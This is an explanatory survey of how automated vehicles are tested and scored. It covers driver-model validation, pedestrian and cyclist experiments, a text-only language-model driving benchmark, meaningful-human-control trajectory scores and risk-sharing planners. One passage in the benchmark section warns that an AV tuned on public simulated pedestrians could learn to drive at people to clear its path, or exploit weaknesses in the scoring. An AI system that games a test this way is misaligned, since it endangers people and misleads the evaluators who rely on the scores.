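In *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) did this for a driver model from one of the first AV controllers designed to predict how human drivers would respond to the AV. The model assumes that drivers want to keep a preferred speed, stay in their lane, stay on the road and avoid collisions. An algorithm works out from a recorded manoeuvre how much each aim mattered to the driver.

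The researchers took 5,581 lane changes that drones had filmed above German motorways. The algorithm failed on 2,302 of them, leaving 3,279 simulated drivers. Each then faced the same situation as the human driver it was based on.

| Behaviour | Simulated drivers | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% | 100% |
| Crashed | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind the car ahead | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

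Of the simulated drivers, 41.7% crashed or left the road, despite very favourable conditions: each was trained on the same event and was given the future movements of every nearby vehicle. Counting failed attempts, the model reproduced the human driver's choice in only 24% of the lane changes. The simulated drivers that did change lanes tended to do so later than the humans, at a shorter time to collision (TTC).

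This was a single early model, so the result does not show that every driver model is this bad. The simulated drivers planned only a fifth of a second ahead, which may explain some of the crashes. But according to Siebinga and colleagues, developers had not checked two of the most common types of model against natural driving before using them in AV controllers.

One recommendation is to check first whether a model chooses the same manoeuvre as people do, and then whether it carries it out in the same way. Measuring only the average distance from the human's path can hide a crash, because a simulated car may stray only slightly from that path and still hit a vehicle in the next lane.

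In August 2026, Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) announced that BERTHA, a European research project, had developed open-source models of how different people drive. The announcement contains no figures on how closely the models match real drivers. A benchmark with crossings and bike lanes would also need models of pedestrians and cyclists.

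### Tests with real pedestrians and cyclists

Researchers can use real people instead of simulated ones, but must then keep them safe. Soni and Fox had 27 people each cross 20 times in front of a real AV. The AV played a version of chicken in which it chose between slow and fast every half second. For safety, its top speed was 0.2 metres a second, far below walking pace, and an operator on board could stop it at any time. Participants had to take very small steps so that they moved slowly too.

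The participants became more likely to yield as they got closer, much as the game predicted. But the game fitted their behaviour best if they were assumed to regard a crash as no worse than a three-second delay. Soni and Fox suggest that people trusted the operator to intervene, and that the three-second figure partly reflects the discomfort of a near miss. The operator made three emergency stops. The participants involved said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive, so the safety measures had changed the behaviour that the experiment was meant to study.

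The experimenter tried to keep the contests even by starting the AV closer after a pedestrian won and further away after a pedestrian lost. Pedestrians won 57% of the contested situations, but because of these adjustments, that figure is a poor guide to ordinary roads. Even with the adjustments, only 572 of 5,773 recorded data points involved a conflict, which shows how hard it is to stage one with real people.

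In *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, Kaiser, Groß and colleagues (2025) at the Technical University of Berlin put a person on a stationary bicycle and a real automated shuttle bus on a test bench. The two are kept apart but take part in the same virtual scene, shown to the cyclist on one screen and to the shuttle's camera on another. The cyclist can brake or steer and the shuttle responds, without any risk of a collision.

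In 12 trials at about 4.5 km/h, the shuttle followed the cyclist along similar paths on the test bench and on a real track. Most of the cyclist's actions took 0.14 to 0.24 seconds to register, but pedalling took more than a second. Kaiser and colleagues expect this delay to have little effect on how real the ride feels. It could matter more in a negotiation, because a cyclist who speeds up to claim a gap would appear to hesitate.

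The trials did not include a conflict of interests, and the scenario with the slow cyclist on the no-passing road would be difficult to test this way. The cyclist's screen covers a 100-degree view, and the researchers have not yet added directional sound. A cyclist would probably not feel crowded by a car behind them that they could neither see nor hear.

### Making the test repeatable and hard to exploit

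Kumar's benchmark shows how a reactive test can be repeatable without being predictable. In this text-only benchmark, a language model reads a description of the traffic and replies with a driving action. In the standoff scenario, two cars meet at a junction. In the others, a pedestrian may cross or only pretend to, and a driver may or may not make room for a merging car. A hidden setting determines what the other road user intends, so the model has to infer this from their movements.

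Kumar keeps a scenario only if a simple scripted expert beats every fixed policy, such as always going. This table gives success rates over 200 runs, where success means getting through without a crash:

| Driver | Standoff | Pedestrian | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always go | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Always stop | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
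| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.52 |

Elsewhere, Kumar gives the expert's standoff score as 1.00. DeepSeek handled the standoff almost perfectly but ran out of time in 65% of the pedestrian runs, mostly because it stopped and didn't start again. A test with only standoffs would not have revealed this problem. All six language models did worse at merging than the policy of always going. They were small or fairly old models, so their scores are weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

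The test became harder when the other car bluffed by first seeming to yield and then driving on. Qwen's success rate in the standoff fell from 0.90 to 0.40. Adding random noise to the observations did not make the test harder, because the models averaged out the noise over several turns.

But Kumar's benchmark doesn't measure what the other person loses. When the other driver is willing to yield, it always counts taking the gap as the right answer, so an AV that exploited every polite driver would get full marks. A conflict benchmark would also need to record the polite driver's delay.

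Kumar's simulator generates each run from a seed, a number that fixes all the random choices, so that runs can be repeated. Two AVs can then face the same pedestrian, with the same walking speed and willingness to wait, although her path will differ if the AVs drive differently. Many runs are still necessary. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way with 200 runs and about 4 with 500, the minimum that Kumar recommends for future versions.

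Designers can also change one factor and keep the rest of the scenario the same. At the crossing from the start of this section, with the AV starting 20 metres away, they might make these changes:

| Change | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian is egoistic instead of prosocial | Does the AV rely on others to give way? |
| Another car follows closely | Does the AV brake earlier and more gently to protect its driver? |
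| AV starts 50 metres away | Does the AV slow down even when nobody has to wait? |
| AV receives exact positions instead of sensor data | Did it fail to see the pedestrian or decide not to yield? |

If the designers changed two factors at once, they could not tell which one had made the difference.

Random generation alone does not prevent developers from tuning an AV to the test. Kumar's code is public, so a developer could generate millions of practice runs with the same simulated people and learn their habits. If every simulated pedestrian jumped back when a car came within two metres, an AV trained on them could learn to drive at people to clear its path. Kumar warns that the scoring is not yet robust enough to use for training, because a system might learn to exploit its weaknesses.

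Besides varying the scenarios, a benchmark's organisers could keep the final ones secret, along with some of the behaviour of the people in them. Outsiders would then find it harder to notice an unfair scenario or a pedestrian who behaves absurdly, so the organisers could publish each set after using it and write new scenarios for the next round.

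## Can a trajectory be scored from each person's point of view?

A reactive simulation can record that a car stayed close behind a cyclist for 20 seconds and that its passenger lost 10 seconds. To compare trajectories, benchmark designers still have to convert such records into a number for each person. In a 2025 study, Suryana and colleagues give each trajectory separate scores between 0 and 1 for the cyclist, the passenger and the lawmaker, then combine the three. Their method is based on a philosophical theory called meaningful human control.

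### Meaningful human control

*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) traces the theory to the debate about autonomous weapons, in which critics feared that nobody would be responsible for what such a weapon did. Putting a person at the controls does not help much if the system works too fast for anyone to supervise. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore proposed two conditions that a system can meet even when nobody is operating it directly.

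The first condition is the tracking condition from the Delft interview study, which requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons. The second, the tracing condition, requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for it. That person need not be in control at the time of an accident. For example, a drunk driver cannot control a car properly, but responsibility for a crash traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

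Tracking concerns how a system would behave if the reasons were different. *Meaningful human control* (2021) compares it to the way mercury in a thermometer moves with the temperature of the room. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a counterexample, an image classifier that always told wolves from huskies, but only by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. An AV that stays behind a cyclist only because of a solid line has a similar fault. This may suit the cyclist, but the AV would do the same if the cyclist found the car behind frightening.

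The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a system can meet it by responding to the reasons of legislators or designers instead of those of its user, and can be under meaningful human control while pursuing bad goals. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* adds a stricter requirement that a system track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action. A passenger's impatience would then not automatically count as a reason.

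*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) adapted the tracking condition to driving. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reasons a system should track come at several levels: moral (respecting regulations), strategic (going home), tactical (overtaking) and operational (steering). A driver who wants to change lanes smoothly has a tactical reason, and a system that changes lanes abruptly fails to track it.

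Kozlovski points out that the relevant reasons may not single out one best action, even after someone has identified and weighed them all. This matters for any scoring method, because a numerical score hides it by nearly always putting one trajectory ahead, if only by 0.001.

### From reasons to a number

Suryana and colleagues turn the tracking condition into a score in five steps:

1. List the people affected and their reasons. (The thirteen categories from the expert interviews are possible candidates.)
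2. Use a formula to score each reason from 0 to 1 at every moment of the trajectory.
3. Average each reason's score over the whole trajectory.
4. Combine each person's reasons into a personal score, then add up the personal scores using a weight for each person. The weights sum to 1.
5. Multiply the total by a balance function, which is lower when the weights are unequal.

In the cyclist case each person has only one reason, so the formula is fairly short:

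score = balance × (weight × lawmaker's score + weight × passenger's score + weight × cyclist's score)

The lawmaker cares about keeping to the lane, the passenger (whom the Delft papers call the driver) about time, and the cyclist about safety and comfort. Their scores at each moment are:

lawmaker = e^(−0.2 × metres over the centre line)

passenger = e^(−0.2 × seconds of close following beyond the passenger's limit)

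cyclist = e^(−0.2 × metres inside the cyclist's distance limit) × e^(−0.2 × seconds of close following beyond the cyclist's time limit)

Each factor equals 1 until the AV passes the relevant limit, then falls quickly at first and more slowly later. The study of trajectories does not give the limits numerical values, but in their companion paper on supervision, Suryana and colleagues set them at 8 metres and 5 seconds for the cyclist and 12 metres and 10 seconds for the passenger.

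Suppose the AV has been 6 metres behind the cyclist for 15 seconds. It is in its own lane, so the lawmaker's score is 1. The passenger has waited 5 seconds beyond the limit, so the passenger's score is 0.37. For the cyclist, the AV is 2 metres too close (0.67) and has been there 10 seconds too long (0.14), so the cyclist's score is the product, 0.09. With equal weights, the total at that moment is (1 + 0.37 + 0.09) / 3, or 0.49.

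### Four ways to deal with the cyclist

Suryana and colleagues simulated a rural road with two lanes, each 3.5 metres wide, and no oncoming traffic. They compared four trajectories:

| Trajectory | What the AV does | Whose interests it serves, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| Small-gap overtake | Passes with minimal clearance | Passenger; limited concern for cyclist and lawmaker |
| Medium-gap overtake | Leaves more room | Passenger and cyclist; moderate concern for lawmaker |
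| Large-gap overtake | Leaves the most room and goes furthest into the opposite lane | Cyclist and passenger; least concern for lawmaker |
| Following | Stays behind | Lawmaker; neglects passenger and cyclist |

With equal weights for all three people, the small-gap overtake scored highest and following scored lowest. This is odd, because the researchers describe that overtake as showing little concern for two of the three people.

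The highest-scoring trajectory changed with the weights. The small-gap trajectory scored highest when the passenger's weight was high, the large-gap trajectory when the cyclist's was high, and the following trajectory when the lawmaker's was high. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) stress in the published conference version, *A Framework for Human-Reason-Based Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles*, that a small shift in the weights can abruptly change which trajectory scores highest.

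The published results show the totals only as charts, so the table below uses invented personal scores that produce the same pattern. It omits the balance function.

| Trajectory | Lawmaker | Passenger | Cyclist | Equal weights | Cyclist 60%, others 20% | Lawmaker 90%, others 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | **0.85** | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Medium gap | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
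| Large gap | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | **0.86** | 0.84 |
| Following | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.59 | **0.95** |

If the other two share the remaining weight equally, following wins only when the lawmaker's weight is above about 87%. The lawmaker's scores differ little between trajectories, so even a large weight on them adds little difference between the totals. Even with equal weights, therefore, someone whose score varies widely between trajectories has more influence on the result.

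In the table, the medium gap cannot have the highest total under any weights. Adding 60% of each person's small-gap score to 40% of their large-gap score gives all three people a higher score than the medium gap does, so at least one of those two trajectories always has a higher total. The same may have happened in the study, whose chart of winners has regions for the other three trajectories and for ties, but none for the medium gap. Choosing by weighted total can therefore exclude a compromise that all three people might have accepted.

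### Does the ranking reflect ethics or the choice of constants?

The constant 0.2 appears in every formula, as a loss per metre for the lawmaker, a loss per second for the passenger, and both for the cyclist. Passing one metre too close therefore lowers the cyclist's score as much as following for one second too long. Passing one metre inside the distance limit gives a factor of 0.82, while following for 10 seconds beyond the time limit gives 0.14.

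Suryana and colleagues justify the curved shape by citing psychological research on how people perceive risk, and base the limits on studies of cyclists and drivers. They do not derive the constant from data, and state that others can adjust it. Even the limits vary within the group's work. In *CARE-Drive*, the cyclist starts to feel discomfort after an AV has followed for 10 seconds instead of 5. That change alone makes the cyclist's comfort factor 2.7 times as high once both limits have passed.

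Averaging over time makes a close pass count for still less. Suppose a pass one metre inside the distance limit takes two seconds of a 20-second trajectory, and the cyclist's score is 1 for the other 18. The average is 0.98. If the AV instead spends 20 seconds just inside the distance limit after the time limit has run out, the average is 0.25. In his dissertation, Suryana acknowledges that a plain average is only one way of combining the moments. Another would be to take the worst moment, which gives these results for the cyclist:

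| Constant per metre | Constant per second | How the moments are combined | Close pass | Following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Average | **0.98** | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | Worst moment | **0.82** | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.02 | Average | **0.91** | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.02 | Worst moment | 0.14 | **0.67** |

The cyclist prefers the pass in the first three rows. Reversing that preference in this example takes both a tenfold change in both constants and a different way of combining the moments, so it is fairly stable as long as the alternative is close following. But the average would be a poor safety measure with any constants. If the cyclist's score fell to zero for the full two seconds, the average would still be 0.90. The planner is supposed to rule out collisions beforehand, but it may allow a pass that terrifies the cyclist.

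The small gap's lead over the large gap depends much more on the constants. If the cyclist's distance limit is 8 metres, widening the gap from half a metre to a metre and a half raises the cyclist's score only from 0.22 to 0.27 while the AV is alongside. If the AV is alongside for two seconds of a 20-second trajectory, the cyclist's average rises by 0.005. The wider pass also takes the AV a metre further over the centre line. If that lasts five seconds and the narrower pass would only have touched the line, the lawmaker's average falls by 0.045, about nine times the cyclist's gain.

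Few people would accept that exchange. Riding half a metre from a moving car is frightening and dangerous, whereas a lawmaker has little reason to care whether a car that is already breaking the rule is one metre or two metres over the line. A police officer might consider any crossing a violation, as Suryana and colleagues point out. If every moment over the line scored zero for the lawmaker, a wide pass would score no lower on that measure than a narrow one of the same duration, and the choice between them could depend on the cyclist's interest.

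The formula generally penalises crossing the line lightly. The lawmaker's score is still 0.70 when the vehicle is in the middle of the oncoming lane, 1.75 metres over the line, and 0.50 when it is at the far edge of the road. By comparison, the passenger's score falls to 0.50 after only three and a half seconds of waiting beyond the limit.

The formulas also contain a loophole. The passenger's score falls only while the AV is within 12 metres of the cyclist, so an AV that follows at 13 metres can keep a perfect score from all three points of view indefinitely. It stays in its lane and does not crowd the cyclist, and the formula ignores the passenger's delay, even though the passenger travels no faster than at 11 metres. Every overtake that crosses the line scores lower. Any other distance limit would create the same loophole. The low score for following in the simulation must therefore come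 from following closely, and the finding that overtaking is better does not extend to an AV that stays more than 12 metres back.

As with NAVSIM, the explicit formulas make such problems easier to find. But the published ranking mainly results from treating a metre and a second as equally important, so it is not evidence that a small gap is ethically best.

### What the balance function does

Suryana and colleagues added the balance function so that nobody's reasons drop out entirely. It compares the actual weights with ideal ones, normally equal:

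balance = (1 − spread / size of the ideal weights) × smallest ratio of an actual weight to its ideal

The spread is the root mean square difference between the actual and ideal weights. The size is the square root of the sum of the squared ideal weights, which is 0.577 for three equal weights. The balance is 1 when the weights are equal and zero if anyone's weight is zero.

In the study's example, the passenger has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each. The spread is then 0.189 and the smallest ratio is 0.2 / 0.333, or 0.6. The printed formula gives (1 − 0.189 / 0.577) × 0.6, or 0.40, but the study reports 0.487. Leaving out the division by 0.577 gives (1 − 0.189) × 0.6, or 0.487, so the researchers probably used a simpler formula than the one they printed. Suryana's dissertation of June 2026 repeats both the printed formula and the 0.487 result.

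The discrepancy does not affect the ranking, because the balance function multiplies all four trajectories' scores by the same number for a given set of weights. If a designer gave the cyclist 1% of the weight and split the rest equally between the other two, the printed formula would cut every score by about 98%, but the same trajectory would still rank first. The exception is a weight of exactly zero, which makes all the scores zero.

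Suryana and colleagues suggest that designers who want to put the law first may have to adjust the balance function as well as the weights. Adjusting it could affect the choice between sets of weights, if that choice were based on the scores, but not the choice of trajectory once the weights are fixed. To protect the cyclist, a benchmark would need something stronger, such as a minimum personal score that every acceptable trajectory has to reach.

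### Replanning when a score falls below 0.7

The companion method uses nearly the same personal scores, but to decide when an AV should reconsider its plan. Suryana and colleagues call it a supervision framework. It works alongside the planner and the controller:

1. The AV follows its planned path while the supervisor calculates the three scores at each time step.
2. If any score drops below 0.7, the supervisor tells the planner to find a new path.
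3. For this search, the planner can temporarily lower the cost of entering areas that the traffic rules prohibit, such as the opposite lane.
4. The controller follows the new path, and the supervisor continues to check the scores.

The researchers simulated the cyclist case with and without supervision:

| | Without supervision | With supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Manoeuvre | Follows, slowing down and speeding up | Follows, then overtakes |
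| Time to reach the goal | 35 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Passenger's score | Falls almost to zero | Falls below 0.7 at 11.5 seconds, later returns to 1 |
| Cyclist's score | Fluctuates and declines | Dips during the pass, then returns to 1 |
| Lawmaker's score | Stays at 1 | Dips during the pass, then returns to 1 |

The supervised AV reached its goal in about half the time. An engineer could use the scores to explain afterwards why it changed its plan. The method also saves computing time, because the planner searches for a new path only when a score is too low.

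However, the simulated AV crossed the line because of the passenger's impatience, which the European expert group does not accept as a reason. In effect, the rule was binding for about 12 seconds and could then be outweighed. An engineer who disagreed with this could let only the cyclist's score suspend the rule, but the choice of trigger is an ethical decision that cannot be derived from the scores.

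The method also fails its own formal requirement that everyone's score stay at or above 0.7. With a distance limit of 8 metres, the cyclist's score drops below 0.7 whenever the car is within about 6.2 metres, and no ordinary two-lane road is wide enough to overtake at that distance. Applied literally, the rule would trigger replanning again during every pass. A single threshold applied at every moment cannot distinguish a brief, necessary loss from a lasting one, which is the opposite of the problem with averaging.

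(The printed formula for the cyclist's distance in the supervision paper also has a reversed sign, so the score would rise above 1 as the car came closer. This looks like a misprint. The formula is correct in the study of trajectories, and the reported scores fell during the pass.)

Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the supervisor only signals that something may be wrong and does not choose between the alternatives. A lower threshold would delay the response, while a higher one could cause constant replanning. The threshold also does not capture how human drivers decide whether it is safe to pass, for example on a hilly road where they cannot see far ahead. The scoring method adds a way to choose between the alternatives. In the study of trajectories, the drop below 0.7 prompts the planner to generate them, and the scores then rank them.

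### The case for using the scores in type approval

Suryana and colleagues propose that authorities could use the scores during type approval, when a government certifies a vehicle model for sale. An authority would not need the manufacturer's source code, because the method evaluates only the planned trajectories. The method should therefore work equally well for traditional planners and for those trained on examples.

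An assessor can also use the method in reverse, starting with the trajectory that an AV chose and working out which weights would make it score best. In the invented table, an AV that follows the cyclist behaves as if the lawmaker had nearly all the weight. One choice fits a wide range of weights, but 40 choices in different scenarios would narrow that range. If they all implied a high weight for the passenger, the assessor would have found that the AV consistently favours its passenger, which a test with several acceptable answers can miss.

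Inferring the weights from the AV's choice seems the more promising use for a benchmark, because the assessor does not have to decide in advance which weights are right. But the assessor needs to know which alternatives the AV rejected, or have a standard set to compare with its choice. The inferred weights also depend on the constants. An AV that leaves cyclists plenty of room could appear to neglect the lawmaker under one constant and to treat everyone equally under another.

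The researchers acknowledge three main limits. They do not say which weights are ethically right, or whether the weights should change with the situation. They assume that the formulas represent people's reasons correctly. And they tested only one AV and one cyclist, without dense traffic or negotiation between road users. The method is a demonstration in simulation, and an authority would have to settle at least the first two limits before using it as a pass-or-fail test.

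High scores would also not prove that an AV meets the tracking condition. An AV that overtakes because its camera missed the solid line could score the same as one that took the cyclist's discomfort into account. To tell them apart, a test has to change the reasons and check whether the behaviour changes, as Suryana and colleagues do in *CARE-Drive*.

### Do people feel that a car responds to their reasons?

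The formulas rely on assumptions about how satisfied people would be, but researchers can also ask people directly. Suryana's dissertation includes an analysis of interviews with 99 users of Tesla's partially automated systems. Drivers usually felt safe and trusted the car when it did what they wanted. But they did not always feel unsafe when it changed lanes or braked in a way they had not wanted. They consistently reported feeling unsafe and losing trust only when the car failed to make the expected manoeuvre in a dangerous situation.

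That pattern does not fit easily with a formula in which dissatisfaction depends only on distance and time. The same unwanted braking might hardly bother a driver on an empty road but alarm one in heavy traffic. A more realistic score would fall faster in dangerous situations.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) measured the feeling more directly. They had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic on a two-way road in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset. The automation controlled the speed and shared the steering with the driver. In each automated drive, it also steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to intervene to prevent a crash. After each drive, participants rated statements such as "the automated vehicle understood my intentions" from 1 to 10.

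The more the driver and the automation pushed the steering wheel in opposite directions, the less the driver felt understood. The data confirmed only this one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and ratings. Contrary to another prediction, drivers felt more in control in the drives where they reacted later to the failure. With only 24 participants, mostly from one university, the study could easily have missed weaker links.

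The automation in this experiment followed a recorded path and never adapted to anyone, so drivers could feel understood by a system that was not tracking their reasons. George and colleagues conclude that careful tuning of the steering may be enough to create this feeling. If a benchmark relied only on drivers' ratings of this feeling, a manufacturer could improve its result by making the steering wheel easier to turn.

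Ratings would be more useful for checking the formulas. George and colleagues asked only drivers, but the formulas also make specific predictions about cyclists and lawmakers. Researchers could ask cyclists to rate each of the four trajectories after experiencing it in a simulator. If most would rather have a car stay behind them for half a minute than have one half a metre to their side, the cyclist's formula is wrong, and the ratings would indicate how much to change its constants.

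## Can a test measure who bears the risk?

The Delft scores cover delay, closeness and rule-breaking, but not how likely a trajectory is to injure someone. A team at the Technical University of Munich built a planner that estimates this likelihood for every road user and uses the estimates to choose a trajectory. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp described the planner in a 2022 preprint, *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the final article in February 2023. Geisslinger's 2024 dissertation, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, reports more results.

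### From a predicted path to a risk

The planner calculates each road user's risk at a given moment as a product:

risk = probability of a collision × expected harm

Starting from a map and the positions of the other road users, it works out a risk for each person in five steps:

1. It generates many possible trajectories for the next two seconds by combining different positions in the lane with different speeds.
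2. A neural network predicts where the others will go, based on the road layout and up to two seconds of their past movement. For each road user it gives a most likely path and a bell-shaped (normal) distribution around it.
3. For each moment, the planner adds up the part of that distribution that the AV itself would occupy. This is the probability of a collision.
4. It multiplies the probability by the estimated harm.
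5. The highest value during the two seconds becomes that road user's risk for the trajectory. Adding up the moments would count the same possible crash many times.

Harm depends mainly on how abruptly a crash changes someone's speed:

speed change of A = relative speed × mass of B / (mass of A + mass of B)

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram AV travelling at 30 km/h runs into a cyclist riding at 10 km/h in the same direction, and cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kilograms. The relative speed is 20 km/h. The crash changes the cyclist's speed by 18.9 km/h and the AV's by only 1.1 km/h. A second formula converts the speed change into a value between 0 and 1:

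harm = 1 / (1 + e^(c0 − c1 × speed change − c2))

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash data, separately for people inside vehicles and for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The constant c2 depends on which part of a vehicle is hit. The model estimates the probability that the crash causes at least a serious injury. In the raw data, a crash on the driver's side looked worse than the same crash on the passenger side, because the passenger seat is often empty. Geisslinger corrected this by treating both sides alike. The model also ignores age and gender.

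### Four principles in one formula

Suppose an AV can choose between three trajectories with these invented risks, in millionths:

| Trajectory | Passenger | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Total | Sum of differences between pairs | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 5 | **6** | 10 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | **0** | 4 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 4 | **3** |

A planner that minimises total risk picks option A, although the pedestrian then bears five sixths of that risk. One that aims to equalise risk picks B, and one that protects the worst-off person picks C.

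Trajectory B illustrates what philosophers call the levelling-down objection to equality. All three people face more risk in B than in C, so the only reason to prefer B is that its risks are equal. Geisslinger gives a more extreme case, in which choosing the more equal option means choosing certain, maximal harm to two people over a 10% chance of slight harm to one of them.

The Munich planner combines these principles with a fourth, responsibility:

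risk cost = w1 × average risk + w2 × average difference between pairs + w3 × (greatest possible harm)^γ − w1 × average of (responsibility × risk)

The planner looks for a low cost. The formula here is the corrected version from the dissertation, since the preprint repeats the average risk in the last term, apparently by mistake. The exponent γ is at least 1 and shrinks the third term, which would otherwise outweigh the others because it leaves out the small probabilities.

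This version of the worst-off principle differs from the one in the table because it leaves out the probabilities. On its own, it would accept a one-in-100 chance of a harm of 0.8 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a harm of 0.9, although the risk it accepts is almost 9,000 times as high as the one it avoids. Geisslinger acknowledges the problem and relies on the other terms to limit it.

If the third term used the highest risk from the table, the choice under equal weights would be C. But combining the principles can still lead to levelling down. If equality had more than about 56% of the weight, the choice would be B, however the rest was split between the other two principles.

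Responsibility is a number from 0 to just under 1 that measures how far a road user created the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues base it on whether the person broke a traffic rule, how heavy their vehicle is, and how much opportunity they had to avoid the collision. If the pedestrian in the example had run into the road and received a value of 0.5, only half her risk would count towards the total, which would fall from 6 to 3.5 for A and from 7 to 5.5 for C. Her risk would still count in full towards equality, as would her possible harm towards the worst-off term. The value can't reach 1 because her risk would then not count towards the total.

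The researchers hope this will discourage people from stepping in front of automated vehicles for fun, but admit that the software may misjudge why someone ran into the road.

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. It must choose a trajectory below this limit if one exists. Otherwise, it ignores comfort and travel time and minimises the risk cost alone. In one simulation, an AV came up behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. It overtook when it had no limit but stayed behind when the limit was one in 10 million, although it had no rule about overtaking.

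### Who was hurt in the simulations

The Munich experiments, run before 2025, used 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, an open collection for testing planners. The scenarios covered city streets, country roads and motorways in Europe, the United States and China. Some came from recorded traffic and others were designed to be dangerous. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the AV's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

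In the article, the researchers weighted total risk, equality and the worst-off person equally. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical and selfish planners exposed the AV to similar risks, but the ethical planner exposed everyone else, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much lower ones.

For the dissertation, Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey. The 247 participants whose answers he used made nine choices between options that put two strangers at different risks. On average, their choices implied weights of 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for the worst-off person and 11.7% for equality. Most participants were men, and many were German or in their twenties. Geisslinger points out that the average is a compromise between their views and doesn't mean that they agreed.

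The table shows the total estimated harm from all crashes in the 2,000 scenarios. Each total can be read roughly as the expected number of seriously injured road users. The figures for other vehicles come from subtracting the harm to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, from the harm to everyone outside the AV.

| Planner | AV | Other vehicles | Vulnerable road users | Total |
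|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical (survey weights) | 9.48 | 4.23 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.16 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Standard | 12.30 | 8.63 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 4.00 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 4.61 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 6.55 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical one reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 56%, but increased harm to the AV by 6% and to people in other vehicles by 34%. In absolute terms, the increase for people in other vehicles was about twice the AV's. Geisslinger describes the result as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the AV, which leaves out this larger increase. Comparing the AV with all other road users combined would also have hidden it.

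The case for this particular combination of principles is weak. A planner that minimised total risk did almost as well as the combined planner for vulnerable road users and slightly better overall, and a single crash could reverse either difference. The planner that followed only the equality principle protected vulnerable road users best, but its total harm was 36% higher than the total-risk planner's. The planner that followed only the worst-off principle harmed vulnerable road users more than the selfish planner did, probably because it ignored how likely each harm was.

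These numbers are weak evidence about ordinary roads. The scenarios were so hard that the winning planners in a 2023 competition on the same platform solved at most half of those they faced. The other road users followed fixed paths and never braked for the AV, so the researchers could not test the responsibility term. This may also be why a stricter risk limit did not always help. A limit of one in 100,000 reduced total harm from 15.21 to 12.00, but a limit of one in a million reduced it only to 12.73.

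### Risk as the other driver sees it

The Munich planner estimates everyone's risk from the information available to the AV. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that two road users can face different risks from the same encounter. For example, when an AV overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in, the other driver doesn't know the path the AV has planned and may have no time to react.

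Their planner therefore also estimates how well the others can predict the AV. In a merging scenario, the AV accelerated into a narrow gap when the planner assumed that the other drivers could predict its movements well. It slowed down and took a larger gap further back when the planner assumed they could not.

The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios with three versions of the planner. One minimised the AV's risk, another minimised the risk to other road users, and the third minimised the average of the two. Minimising the average instead of the AV's risk alone lowered the others' estimated risk by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the AV's by 7.5% to 8.7%. In the 547 T-junction scenarios, the AV also covered about 1% less distance. Minimising only the others' risk worked worst overall, because it put the AV in much more danger without consistently protecting the others better.

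This supports the Munich finding that a small sacrifice by the AV can benefit others more. But here too, the other vehicles did not react, and the percentages describe modelled risk instead of injuries. The researchers also had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of how people predict an AV's behaviour are still at an early stage.

### Are the principles justified?

In 2023 Lando Kirchmair, a legal scholar, and Norbert Paulo, a philosopher, criticised the Munich team for not sufficiently justifying its ethical choices. Tolksdorf and colleagues report objections that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles may directly oppose each other in some scenarios.

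The worst-off principle may be an example of the first problem. The Munich team takes it from the philosopher John Rawls, who was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not about driving decisions made within seconds. The second problem occurs in the example, where each principle selects a different one of the three trajectories.

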